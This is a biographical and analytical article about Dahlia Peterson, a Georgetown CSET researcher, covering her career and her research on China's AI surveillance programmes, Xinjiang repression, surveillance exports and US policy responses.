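# Dahlia Peterson: career and research on Chinese surveillance and AI

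## Education, early posts and career at CSET

Dahlia Peterson is an American analyst of Chinese technology. She is best known for her research on how China's police use artificial intelligence for surveillance, including networks of street cameras and software that flags people for questioning. She did most of this work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, where she was first a Research Analyst and later the State Department Fellow. She also wrote about China's AI education and workforce, and about the supply chain for computer chips.

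Peterson's work is valuable largely because of its sources. In the CSET policy brief *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (2020), she argued that several nationwide surveillance programmes had escaped sustained attention, and she pieced together accounts of some of them from Chinese planning documents and trade journals. She wrote for policymakers and included proposals on export controls, sanctions and technical standards. According to CSET, The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and WIRED have quoted her, and in February 2023 she testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security implications of economic relations with China.

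### Training and first posts

Peterson holds a bachelor's degree in economics and Chinese language from the University of California, Berkeley, with a minor in China studies, and a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown. Her official biographies give no year for either degree, but she completed the master's between June 2022 and February 2023. The author note in Peterson and Hoffman's *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (June 2022) describes her as still working towards it, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dahlia Peterson*, a short biography for her February 2023 testimony, lists it as completed. She therefore studied for the degree while holding a post at CSET, where she may have worked full time on the same subjects.

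Before CSET she held three short posts in or near the US government. One was at the commission that later heard her testimony. Another was with the Virtual Student Federal Service, a State Department programme through which students work remotely for federal agencies. The third was at the US embassy in Beijing with the Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department arm that helps American firms sell abroad. Most of her biographies say she "worked for" these bodies, but the author note in Millward and Peterson's *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang* (2020) uses "interned", which is more exact and fits a student programme better. The dates and order of the posts are undocumented.

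She also contributed to DigiChina, a joint project of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and the think tank New America. According to Lawfare's profile of the project's editor, Graham Webster, DigiChina aims to "translate, contextualize, and analyze Chinese digital policy documents". DigiChina's own profile of Peterson describes her as a recent Berkeley graduate who researches China's AI and big data surveillance and its cybersecurity policy. The profile is undated and lists none of her pieces, so the size of her contribution is unclear. It does not mention CSET, so it probably dates from before she joined. If so, she had chosen surveillance as her subject before she had a research post.

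### Research Analyst, then State Department Fellow

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence services. CSET's *Who We Are* describes the centre's output as non-partisan analysis of emerging technology for national security policymakers. Its analysts work with data scientists who gather and process large amounts of material, much of it technical or in foreign languages, and the centre maintains nearly 60 datasets. It also translates important foreign documents on AI into English, for its own staff and for outsiders, so it had a clear use for a young analyst who read Chinese.

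Peterson must have joined CSET in 2019, because the centre was founded that January and credits her and her colleague Remco Zwetsloot with a December 2019 article on China's difficulty in attracting foreign talent. She was a Research Analyst by September 2020 and still held that title in February 2023.

Her research broadened in those years. In 2020 her listed subjects were Chinese surveillance, Western companies' role in it, and protecting American research from outside threats. By June 2022, AI education and the AI workforce were listed alongside surveillance. In the commission's February 2023 biography, education and workforce come first, followed by surveillance, which she "also studies". That order may partly reflect the topic of the hearing, which was how China trains its workforce.

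At some point after that hearing, Peterson became CSET's State Department Fellow. All the other evidence suggests she was a CSET researcher on loan to the department, though the title could also describe a diplomat on loan to a university. CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders* describes public service fellowships that the centre arranges with federal agencies for its own researchers in the later part of their time there. The researchers see policymaking from the inside, and the agencies get their expertise. Peterson had been at the centre for more than three years, so she was the kind of researcher the scheme is for.

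The closest parallel is the career of Peterson's colleague Ryan Fedasiuk, who was also a CSET research analyst on China with a Georgetown master's in security studies. He became a "Non-Resident State Department Fellow", a position that CSET's *Ryan Fedasiuk* describes as "Public Service Fellow at the U.S. Department of State". Peterson probably held the same kind of fellowship, but this is an inference, because her title lacks the words "Non-Resident" and CSET's account of the fellowships names only the current holder, who works at the federal cybersecurity agency. Her bureau, duties and length of service are undocumented.

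By July 2026, CSET described her fellowship in the past tense and no longer included her on its staff list, *Our Team*. CSET does not name a later employer, and no known official page lists a later post.

### Relation to Brookings

The Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, published two papers that Peterson co-wrote and put her on a public panel, but it never called her a Brookings scholar.

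Brookings described Peterson as "a research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology" (CSET) in the September 2020 paper on Xinjiang that she wrote with the Georgetown historian James Millward. Her June 2022 paper on surveillance exports, written with Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gave substantially the same description. She spoke at an online event on digital authoritarianism on 12 September 2022, and the participant list in Brookings' *Technology and the Security of Democratic Societies* (2022) also gives her position as Research Analyst at CSET.

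That list is the best evidence of the three because it also gives the Brookings titles of speakers who had them, including Chris Meserole and Sarah Kreps from Peterson's panel. Caitlin Talmadge, who spoke in an earlier session, is listed as both a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings and an associate professor at Georgetown. If Peterson had held even an unpaid Brookings fellowship alongside her Georgetown job, the list would presumably have shown both.

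Brookings published and hosted the papers, but CSET treated them as the work of its own analyst. CSET's announcement of the 2022 paper, titled *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, described it as a report co-written by "CSET Research Analyst Dahlia Peterson" and directed readers to Brookings for the text. In 2020, Millward and Peterson had thanked Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Lynne Weil, among others, for help with editing. In January 2022, CSET's team page listed Mikolic-Torreira as its director of analysis and Weil as its director of external affairs.

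### Research from Chinese public sources

Peterson used open-source research, which draws conclusions from material that anyone may lawfully read. Most of this material on Chinese policing is in Chinese and was written for other audiences. Procurement notices list what an agency wants to buy, or who won the contract and at what price. Fedasiuk's publications listed by CSET include a 2021 report on the Chinese military based on nearly 350 such contracts. Planning documents set out what lower officials should build and by when. In the trade press, camera makers and installers discuss where the next orders will come from. State media report successes and often exaggerate them.

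In her 2020 brief, Peterson took the aims of Sharp Eyes, a programme that extends video surveillance to the countryside, from a document that China's state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued in May 2015. The document's title mentions only the networking of public security video surveillance, so a search for "Sharp Eyes" could miss it. She used Chinese security-industry websites for the history of the urban camera networks and state-run newspapers for the number of cameras.

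Peterson's Chinese let her assess sources that an analyst who didn't read the language would have needed translated, as one endnote shows. In March 2020 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, issued a collection of cases in which digital tools had helped against COVID-19. Peterson cited it for an "AI Close Contact Catcher" from the state-owned company Potevio, which claimed to trace the contacts of infected people even if they wore masks, by detecting pedestrians. She also cited the collection for the point that even when authorities share data, it is hard to draw quick conclusions about a person from many separate streams. She noted in the endnote that an "excerpted translation" was "available upon request".

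Peterson often linked to archived copies of Chinese web pages instead of the live ones, which matters because inconvenient pages are sometimes deleted. Millward and Peterson give the example of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that advertised its ability to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, and then deleted the material from its website.

The sources vary considerably in quality. Peterson relied on a "planning outline" from a document-sharing site for the hours during which Skynet, the urban camera programme, watches different kinds of street. Her endnote gives no author, agency or date for the outline. She cited Baidu's online encyclopedia, which users edit, for the early spread of a sister programme called Safe Cities. She signalled some of this doubt by repeatedly using words such as "purportedly", and she warned that there is no reliable count of cameras with facial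 recognition. The brief's passages on predictive policing draw almost entirely on Human Rights Watch, investigative journalists and other English-language sources, so her language skills add most in the passages on the camera programmes.

Peterson acknowledged a selection problem, since she chose her programmes partly because open-source information about them was available. Any that the police kept out of public documents would be missing from her list, however important they were.

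Information from China has become harder to get since Peterson began her research. *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023), a guide by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, dates the decline to 2017 and attributes it to changing censorship tactics and rules that reduce anonymity online. According to CSET's *Surveillance* page, Peterson spoke to the press about the difficulty in 2022. In *Navigating Through The Fog*, published in the Journal of Contemporary China, Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch, Trauth-Goik and colleagues (2026) describe growing obstacles for scholars of Chinese surveillance and censorship, including poor access to good information, both in the field and online, and concerns about the safety of research participants. Bellingcat adds that a technique often stops working once the Chinese authorities learn of it. This is awkward for an analyst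 like Peterson, because officials in China can use the detailed endnotes that let readers check her claims to see which documents foreigners have been reading.

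## How China's surveillance programmes work: her research of 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021 Peterson published four works on how the Chinese police collect information about people and act on it. The first was *Sharper Eyes* (2019), a three-part series about one camera programme, which she wrote with Joshua Rudolph for China Digital Times, a website covering Chinese politics and censorship. A book chapter and the CSET brief on China's surveillance state followed in 2020. In September 2021 Brookings' TechStream site published her article *How China Harnesses Data Fusion to Make Sense of Surveillance Data*, which CSET also carries. It covers what the police could do once they joined camera footage to other records.

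### Sharp Eyes

Peterson and Rudolph chose Sharp Eyes because they thought it had received too little attention compared with better-known subjects, such as social credit and the public shaming of offenders identified by facial recognition. The name comes from "The people have sharp eyes", a slogan of the Cultural Revolution, when the Communist Party encouraged people to inform on neighbours and relatives. In a passage quoted by CSET, Peterson and Rudolph concluded that the programme combined new technology with Mao-era methods of getting the public to keep watch, and that officials could use it to persecute dissent.

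Nine government and Party bodies launched Sharp Eyes in 2015, aiming to cover the countryside by 2020. Officials blamed high rural crime on a shortage of police and cameras. The programme began in Linyi, in Shandong province, where the local government upgraded residents' cable television boxes. Residents could then watch surveillance feeds at home and report a crime by pressing a button on the remote control. Staff in a command centre reviewed the footage, took the reports and sent police. Phone apps worked similarly, and one scheme organised households into groups that watched for incidents and reported them. Peterson noted that some citizens disliked having surveillance brought into their homes. She attributed the television scheme's slogan, "remote control in hand, safety in heart", to the Ministry of Public Security in 2020 and to the Ministry of Justice in 2021, without explaining the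 change.

Reporting from before the series supports this account. According to Global Voices' *With 'Sharp Eyes', Smart Phones and TV Sets Are Watching Chinese Citizens* (2018), one woman said she had used the alarm button on her remote to help police arrest a burglar. The article also cites a count by the state-run Legal Daily of more than 360,000 cameras in Linyi, about an eighth of Shandong's total. In the village of Anxi, the Los Angeles Times (2018) found a control room with 16 screens and video going out to phones and some televisions. The local Party secretary said a camera had caught a man with a fire, and that he put out the flames and ran. Everyone knew who he was, the secretary said, so he would never dare do it again. None of this needs artificial intelligence, and the deterrent in Anxi was that the neighbours were watching.

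Sharp Eyes also reached cities, including Beijing and Guangzhou, where it relied more on software. According to the state-run Global Times, a system in Yizhuang, a Beijing suburb, marks an anomaly on a map and sounds an alarm, and staff then notify the responsible officials, who go to the scene.

ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, part of a large study of government purchasing, cites China Digital Times for the 3.1 billion yuan that the central government distributed to Sharp Eyes projects between 2015 and the end of 2017. It converts this to $463,000, but at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar the correct figure is roughly $463 million. ChinaFile credits only the website, so it is unconfirmed whether the yuan figure came from Peterson and Rudolph's series. Global Voices had already published it in April 2018, from a business-sector report, so the series was not the original source. Central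 funding covered only part of the programme's cost. ChinaFile counted more than 14.3 billion yuan in purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, in a dataset that ran to May 2020 and that it considered incomplete.

### From paper files to Skynet

Peterson's chapter "Foreign Technology and the Surveillance State" (2020), in the book *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, starts with surveillance methods that predate cameras. After 1949 the state kept track of people through their work units, a household registration system and secret political files. This worked while most people stayed in one place and one job. After the economic reforms of 1978, people moved around and found private work, and officials learned less from the files. The leadership concluded from the democracy protests of 1989 that it needed closer surveillance.

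The chapter is mainly about where the new equipment came from. In *China’s Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, a review of the book, Vann summarised Peterson's argument that China used foreign technology, including Western AI and chips, to build what is probably the most intrusive state monitoring in modern history. An AP investigation (2025) went further and found that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" the system.

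In the 2020 brief, Peterson explained that the Ministry of Public Security started the Golden Shield Project in the early 2000s, first with population databases, identity checks and internet surveillance, and then with cameras. Citing state media, she reported that the ministry had logged personal information on 96 percent of citizens between 2003 and 2006. However, one of the two sources in her endnote is Boxun, a Chinese-language news site run from the United States.

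The camera networks grew out of two programmes that people in China often treat as one. Safe Cities, from 2003, combined policing with traffic management and disaster warnings. Skynet followed in 2005 with a narrower purpose. It sends footage from cameras in streets, stations and other public places through network gateways to police command centres, where officers can watch it. By 2018 it purportedly had 20 million cameras in 16 cities and provinces. Chinese media often call Skynet a facial recognition system, but Peterson pointed out that facial recognition was rudimentary when the programme began.

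State media also claimed that Skynet could scan the entire Chinese population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. Peterson contrasted this with a statement by a vice president of Megvii, one of China's leading facial recognition companies, who said that the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than about 1,000 faces at a time. He said that connecting to a supercomputer over the internet was too great a security risk.

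Skynet's search speed and the Megvii limit of 1,000 faces may not measure the same thing. A computer might compare one face with 1.4 billion stored photographs in a second and still be unable to process a crowd on live video. If so, the limit does not contradict the search speed, but it does refute the impression that Skynet watches everyone at once. The limit dates from 2018, however, and is a poor guide to what current hardware can do. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an error rate of 0.2 percent, applied to 1.4 billion people, would produce 2.8 million mistakes.

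Old cameras were another obstacle, since adding facial recognition to them tends to produce poor images or slow responses. Peterson thought deep learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, might help. Her evidence came from manufacturers such as Hikvision, which said its average accuracy had risen by 38 percent.

### The COVID-19 forecast

Peterson wrote the brief during the first months of the pandemic, when Chinese cities were adopting health codes. The version in the payment app Alipay had 700 million users in more than 200 cities. A user entered an identity number, an address and recent contacts, and the app returned a colour that determined where the person could go. Some apartment buildings linked their facial recognition gates to the codes and admitted only residents with a green code. The app shared data with the Ministry of Public Security, according to an analysis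 of its source code.

She predicted that these tools would "likely outlast the pandemic". She argued that China had a record of deploying surveillance regardless of its effect on human rights, and had no comprehensive privacy law. She found no substantive legal discussion of when the tracking should end. The internet regulator had issued a notice in February 2020 restricting the data to disease control, but it was unclear how officials would apply it. Some officials wanted to expand the codes. Hangzhou was considering an app that would score each resident's health from zero to 100 and lower the score for drinking wine or sleeping too little.

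The forecast was wrong about the codes' use as a daily pass. In December 2022, China dropped most of its COVID-19 controls and telecom companies shut down the national travel-tracking code. People soon stopped needing a green code to enter most public places. In March 2023, the city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed a billion items of personal data from the pandemic. One of her reasons for the forecast no longer applied by then, because China had passed a general law on personal information in 2021.

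Her fear of misuse proved better founded. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, many of whom were trying to travel there to protest over frozen savings. The authorities punished five officials, so this was not openly accepted policy, but the episode showed how easily officials could use a health tool to stop a demonstration. Cameras are harder to trace than an app. ChinaFile reported that during the pandemic some people found new ones outside or inside their apartments, and it is unclear how many remain.

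### Data fusion and the Police Cloud

By 2021 Peterson thought foreign governments were paying too much attention to facial recognition and too little to data fusion, the merging of separate datasets. The police learn little from a camera image, a hotel booking or a phone number alone. If they can connect all three to one person, they know where he slept, whom he met and how to reach him.

Peterson's 2021 article explains how Sharp Eyes is meant to do this. Cameras record faces and number plates at places such as hospitals, hotels, internet cafes and road junctions. The programme also aims to collect "virtual identities", including phone numbers, accounts on the messaging app WeChat and the hardware addresses of devices. According to ChinaFile's study, one way to collect them is with "WiFi sniffers", sometimes mounted beside the cameras, which pick up identifying signals from passing phones.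 The authorities then add location data and send everything to a "societal resource integration platform", which compares it with video from public and private cameras.

Peterson wrote that such platforms "exist in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces". ChinaFile, whose study she used elsewhere in the article, had found procurement notices from four other provinces and Beijing that "mentioned the need for" one. If those notices were her evidence, she treated platforms that officials wanted to buy as ones they already had.

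The same problem affects her account of the Police Cloud, which the Ministry of Public Security launched in 2015. In the 2020 brief, Peterson described it as a single national database. Provincial computing centres are supposed to combine data from identity cards, camera footage, medical histories, supermarket memberships, deliveries, hotel stays, biometrics and petitions to the government. Police could use the combined data to follow someone's movements, find previously unknown associates, and supposedly predict a protest or an attack.

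Her main source was a 2017 Human Rights Watch report, but Maya Wang, a senior researcher there, was more cautious. Wang told ChinaFile that her organisation had documented equipment purchases but knew much less about "whether or not the integration has happened". ChinaFile concluded that no single database held all of China's surveillance data. Peterson's later article refers to provincial centres, which fits the evidence better.

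The police use these systems most intensively against "focus personnel", a label with seven categories, including petitioners, terrorism suspects and people accused of "undermining social stability". Local officials can interpret these terms broadly. ChinaFile found that Party officials in one Guangxi district wanted to concentrate not only on former prisoners and drug users but also on the elderly, the disabled and women of childbearing age. A district of Hangzhou bought a camera system that could hold up to 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm settings.

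### One person in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Data fusion has gone furthest in Xinjiang, where the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) links people's records directly to officers on the street. The following case is invented, but its steps come from Peterson's 2020 and 2021 accounts.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) links Uyghurs' identity cards to their face, height and blood type, and tracks where their phones, cards and vehicles go. It flags behaviour such as driving someone else's car, using WhatsApp, connecting through a virtual private network or consuming "too much" electricity as suspicious. Uyghurs visiting a shopping mall may also have to walk through a "data door", which resembles an airport metal detector. The door scans their face, checks their identity card and reads identifying numbers from their phone.

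The IJOP then notifies an officer, who takes her aside for questioning. At a checkpoint, police may also plug her phone into a device called an "anti-terrorism sword" to download the phone's contents, which also go into the system. They can release her, detain her or send her to an internment camp. If they release her, the threat level the IJOP assigns her limits where she may travel, and she may run into a "virtual fence" at the next checkpoint.

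The software flags the woman, and an officer then decides what happens to her. Peterson did not explain how the IJOP weighs different signs, so it is unclear whether the borrowed car alone would have set off the alert. She also briefly described a second Xinjiang system, the Tianshan Anti-terrorism Cloud, which a professor at a paramilitary police university developed in 2019 from a database of attacks since 1990. It is supposed to warn soldiers of terrorism in advance. She reported that it was apparently in use but acknowledged that little was known about how it worked.

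Neither Skynet nor Sharp Eyes started in Xinjiang, so Peterson qualified the description, often used by writers, of the region as the testbed for Chinese surveillance. ChinaFile's evidence supports her, as it found the same kinds of equipment across China, including cameras in Guangxi meant to photograph drivers separately from their cars. Xinjiang differed most in its dense network of checkpoints and its targets. The authorities there watch whole ethnic groups, while police elsewhere concentrate on particular individuals.

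### Information islands

Peterson recognised that the system has gaps. Chinese officials complain of "information islands", data that one office holds and others cannot use. Some of the causes are technical, such as incompatible formats and unreliable records, and others are bureaucratic. A city police bureau may pass data up to its province but not share it with the city's transport department. Peterson noted in 2020 that officials in charge of merging data may also be reluctant to take risks.

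Her best example is from Beijing, which in 2019 sought a platform to gather footage from about 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments, with room to expand to a million. She took the case from ChinaFile, which found it in a procurement notice, so it is evidence of a plan. It also shows that four years after the launch of Sharp Eyes, departments in the capital still could not readily see each other's footage. Purchasing was fragmented too, as the roughly 22,000 contract awards in ChinaFile's data came from more than 8,500 separate state and Party agencies, each buying for its own needs.

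People disagree about how reassuring this is. Samantha Hoffman, who later wrote with Peterson, told ChinaFile that observers underestimated how much standardisation was under way. She said these projects spanned many years or decades and could be effective without being perfect. Peterson took a similar view. She listed the reforms meant to break up the islands, including a 2017 Party instruction that local governments build comprehensive information platforms.

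Recent evidence suggests that Peterson was right to concentrate on data fusion, and that isolated data systems persist. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), a US-funded foundation, listed "city brains", which combine many data streams to monitor a city, among the main technologies of Chinese social control. In June 2025 Biometric Update reported that the Hong Kong police were linking the cameras of different government departments, under the name Sharp Eyes, because the departments' systems might not be compatible, much the same problem Beijing had in 2019.

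Since April 2025, a national regulation on public video systems has banned cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms and required operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. CCP Deconstructed's *Nationwide Surveillance Infrastructure and Offline Enforcement*, an anonymous online guide, discusses the regulation together with Skynet and Sharp Eyes. China now has more rules on video surveillance than it did when Peterson wrote, but they do not reduce the size of the networks.

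The most concrete new material is about foreigners, a group Peterson did not discuss. In *Sharp Eyes*, NetAskari described a web page, left open to the public, that demonstrated a system for tracking foreigners, built for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. Peterson described this kind of platform, built for one local force, but a demonstration page cannot show how well the system works in daily use.

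Outside Xinjiang, it is still very hard to connect any of these systems to a particular arrest. The civil rights lawyer Xu Zhiyong hid from the police for nearly two months without using a mobile phone before they caught him in February 2020. He had sometimes gone out to eat and exercise, so a camera may have recognised him. Wang, of Human Rights Watch, compared looking for proof in such cases to "trying to find a needle in the sea".

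## Xinjiang, sanctions and surveillance exports: her policy work of 2020 to 2022

Peterson also studied how the United States and its allies could respond to Chinese surveillance. Between 2020 and 2022 she proposed export controls, sanctions, new technical standards and reforms to American policing. Her main texts on the subject include two Brookings papers she wrote with James Millward and Samantha Hoffman.

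### The Xinjiang paper with James Millward

Millward and Peterson argued in September 2020 that the crisis in Xinjiang had several causes. Development programmes had largely bypassed Uyghurs, the state was pressing them harder to assimilate, and since the 1990s repression had provoked resistance, which the state met with more repression. Chen Quanguo, who became the region's Party secretary in August 2016, hired 100,000 security personnel in his first year and built thousands of small police stations. From 2017 the authorities interned more than a million people.

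In late 2018 the authorities began sending some internees to work in factories. Many of the factories belonged to the region's paramilitary settler corps or to eastern Chinese provinces, cities and companies. Beijing required 19 eastern provinces and cities to spend between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of their annual revenue on Xinjiang, and some of that money had gone into industrial parks. Millward and Peterson concluded that the camps no longer concerned only Xinjiang, since they involved much of the Chinese economy and the foreign companies that bought from it.

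Their most precise evidence about the IJOP, the region's predictive policing system, comes from classified bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained in 2019. In one week in June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,421 "suspicious persons" in four areas of southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (almost two thirds) to camps, arrested 706 (under 3 percent) as criminals and put 2,096 under "preventive surveillance". What happened to the other 5,936 is unclear. These figures cover a single week early in the campaign, so the proportions may have been different later.

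The paper also covers the companies that built the system. By 2018, nearly 1,400 Chinese companies were competing for contracts in Xinjiang, about 1,000 of them based there. The paper's summary contains a stronger claim, that more than 1,400 companies "are providing" surveillance tools, but not every company that competes for a contract wins one.

Millward and Peterson grouped the companies by how US policy affected them:

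- **Chinese companies on the Entity List.** The US Commerce Department uses this list to restrict exports of American technology to foreign companies and agencies. In October 2019 it added eight Chinese companies and 20 Xinjiang government bodies over human rights abuses in the region. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, which together supplied about a third of the world market for security cameras and related goods. Eight more companies followed in May 2020.
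- **Chinese companies not on the list.** Leon Technology oversaw half of the Safe City projects in Ürümqi, the regional capital, by the end of 2017. It also had a joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company that was on the list. The president of Uniview, another camera maker, told reporters that the scrutiny of China's leading technology companies gave companies like Uniview a chance to grow.
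- **Western suppliers.** Intel and Nvidia sold chips used in Chinese surveillance, and Seagate and Western Digital sold hard drives. At least eight projects of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, required Intel and Nvidia chips for software that picks out Uyghurs.

### Did fear of terrorism drive the repression?

Millward and Peterson disagreed with an influential article in *International Security* by the political scientists Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici. *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang* (Greitens, Lee and Yazici, 2020) summarizes their explanation of why the repression escalated in spring 2017, when officials had been saying that their strategy was working and reported violence had fallen.

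Their answer was that the Party had come to fear terrorism from abroad. Between 2014 and 2016 there were a few contacts between Uyghurs and militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and by the highest estimates 5,000 Uyghurs were fighting in the Middle East. In a leaked speech, Xi Jinping warned that fighters trained in Syria and Afghanistan could attack Xinjiang "at any time". Party officials compared extremism to a virus that could infect people who showed no symptoms, and on that reasoning detained huge numbers of people who had shown no sign of radicalism.

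Millward and Peterson replied that the repression went far beyond religion. The authorities restricted the Uyghur language and locked up secular intellectuals and Uyghur members of the Party. Millward and Peterson counted four clear terrorist attacks on civilians, all between October 2013 and May 2014, and found little evidence that the attackers coordinated with any group outside China. They therefore doubted that China's top leaders really believed they were responding to a jihadist threat.

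Xi's speech is good evidence that they did, at least in part. But fear of jihadists is a poor explanation for detaining secular Party members, which Millward and Peterson's emphasis on forced assimilation explains better. The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to, because Greitens and colleagues were mainly explaining the timing and included assimilation among the longer-term causes.

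The practical disagreement was about how to talk to Beijing. Greitens and colleagues wanted democracies to accept that some of Beijing's fear was genuine, while insisting that it was "not a blank check" for mass abuses. They thought dismissing the fear would encourage China to publicise graphic images of past attacks, and would make it harder to win over countries worried about terrorism. They admitted their approach might not have "a great shot" at changing the Party's mind, but thought it more likely to work than an appeal to human rights alone.

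In the Brookings paper, only Millward objects to this, so Peterson's own view is unknown. Millward thought it would repeat a mistake of 2002, when the United States designated an obscure Uyghur group as a terrorist organisation, apparently to win Chinese support over Iraq. After that, China found it easier to present all Uyghur unrest as terrorism. *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), another response to the International Security article, raises the related concern that what people call the campaign affects which facts about it they consider important.

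### Surveillance exports and the brief with Samantha Hoffman

In June 2022 Peterson and Hoffman examined the spread of surveillance technology outside China. They divided a typical system into four layers. Devices such as cameras and fingerprint scanners collect data, and Wi-Fi or mobile networks carry it. Cloud infrastructure stores the data, and cloud applications analyse it and display the results. A city that buys the cameras may not control the other layers, so it may not know who else can use its footage.

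They also distinguished two uses of facial recognition, both of which rely on a "faceprint", a mathematical description of a face's features. To check someone's identity, for example when a member enters a gym, the software compares their faceprint with a single stored one. To find a wanted person in a crowd, it compares each person's faceprint with many stored ones. The identity check seems harmless, and the Chinese company Megvii has sold the technology for it to a gym in Thailand and an oil rig builder in the United Arab Emirates.

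Peterson and Hoffman argued that even harmless uses of surveillance technology could contribute to repression. A supplier can use good images from its customers to make its software more accurate, then sell that software to police forces. One of their examples was Uniview, which had installed more than 4,000 cameras in an Indonesian bank's cash machines.

This can happen only if the images reach the supplier. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, described a project in Malta by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose director promised that the data would stay in the country and that Huawei would have no direct access to it. She noted that analysts disagreed about whether foreign data would quickly improve Chinese algorithms. Foreign data would probably help most with faces that are rare in Chinese data. At the September 2022 Brookings event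 where Peterson spoke, Ishan Sharma of the Federation of American Scientists gave the example of darker-skinned faces, which facial recognition has historically handled badly.

Legal limits can restrain how a city uses surveillance cameras, but a new government can abolish those limits and keep the cameras. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with facial recognition in 2017, but the city does not use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, has 335 Huawei cameras in a system that alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. Huawei says it did not develop the system's face and number plate recognition. After Myanmar's military returned to power, it removed the legal protections against surveillance and searches without a warrant.

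### Why other countries buy Chinese systems

In her 2020 CSET brief, Peterson wrote that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. The figure evidently comes from a paper she cited by Greitens, whose team had compiled a dataset from company, government and media reports. Greitens counted only systems that combine data from several sources and support a police command centre, so buying Hikvision cameras alone did not qualify a city. The dataset ended in 2019. Other researchers had discussed between 18 and 52 countries, while Huawei alone claimed more than 100 countries and regions, though it had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

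Greitens found that countries important to China's strategy were more likely to adopt the platforms, but so were countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy made little difference. A 12,000-camera project in the Philippines, financed mostly by a Chinese loan, aimed to cut crime by 15 percent and improve police response times by 25 percent.

Peterson and Hoffman put more weight on supply. They wrote that Chinese companies offered equipment cheaply or for free in Latin America, and that China's political system encourages companies to design products around the state's priorities. They knew that foreign leaders cited public safety, but objected that these leaders often failed to define it, which left the systems open to abuse. That objection is fair, but it would not persuade a mayor whose voters are worried about violent crime. Greitens's findings suggest that American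 warnings about China will have little effect in such places unless the United States can also offer help with crime. There was almost no rigorous evidence from outside China on whether the Chinese platforms reduce crime.

### Technical standards and reform at home

Peterson wanted democracies to compete with China over technical standards as well as products. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, adopts standards that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often follow. Millward and Peterson wrote in 2020 that only Chinese companies had submitted facial recognition standards to the ITU since 2016.

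Some of the proposals also recommended where to use the technology, such as in public libraries, where the police could compare visitors' faces with a database of fugitives. A country that adopted such a standard would be taking advice on policing along with the technical specifications.

In both 2020 papers, Peterson proposed that the United States and its allies submit rival standards. By 2022 she and Hoffman could better explain that companies had not done so because taking part in setting standards cost about $300,000 a year per engineer. They proposed subsidies, which 12 of 15 industry groups had recommended when a US standards agency asked for comments.

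They also wrote that companies in democracies had "yet to propose viable alternatives", but their source was a newspaper article from December 2019, which is weak evidence about 2022. Peterson was still calling for government support in September 2022. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has since submitted a rival standard.

She also argued that the United States had to reform its own surveillance before it could persuade others. In 2020 this was a general call to reduce racial injustice and human rights abuses by American companies and institutions. The 2022 brief is more specific, and asks Congress to:

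- require a warrant before police run a facial recognition search
- ban such searches on peaceful protesters
- require notices where the technology is in use
- require algorithms whose results people can explain

Two bills in the previous Congress had proposed warrants. At the Brookings event, Sharma compared American police use of surveillance technology to the "wild west", but said about 15 US cities had rules for consulting residents about new equipment.

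Her most technical proposal was for the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund cameras that protect privacy. Software would automatically blur every face in a crowd, and police would reveal a face only if an investigation required it. European companies already sold similar technology. The weakness is that someone must decide when to reveal a face, so the technology still depends on the legal limits that Myanmar's military removed.

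It would also not help people in China unless the Chinese police chose to use it. In 2020 and 2021 Peterson also suggested research into clothing that confuses cameras. Such clothing would not need the police to cooperate, but anyone who wore it in Xinjiang would presumably attract attention.

### The Entity List and its gaps

Peterson supported the Entity List but repeatedly asked whether it worked. After the 2019 listings, Hikvision and Dahua said they could replace most American components with little or no effect on their products, although some processors would be difficult to replace. Both companies had reason to reassure customers and investors. Hikvision was still a global company in 2022, with equipment at more than 4.8 million internet addresses in 180 countries.

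The list may have worked better on companies that depend on their reputation. Esquel, a Hong Kong shirt maker that supplied famous Western brands, ended a joint venture with Xinjiang's paramilitary corps by May 2020, two months before the Commerce Department listed one of its subsidiaries. Millward and Peterson thought Esquel had already seen the danger to its business. They were unsure whether technology companies, which rely less on consumer brands, would react the same way.

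In her 2021 article on data fusion, Peterson identified another gap. Most companies on the list made products that feed data into the merged systems, such as facial recognition software, rather than specialising in merging data. The United States could therefore restrict many well-known companies and still miss those that merged the data. She suggested that the Commerce Department use lists of data fusion companies that journalists and campaigners had already compiled.

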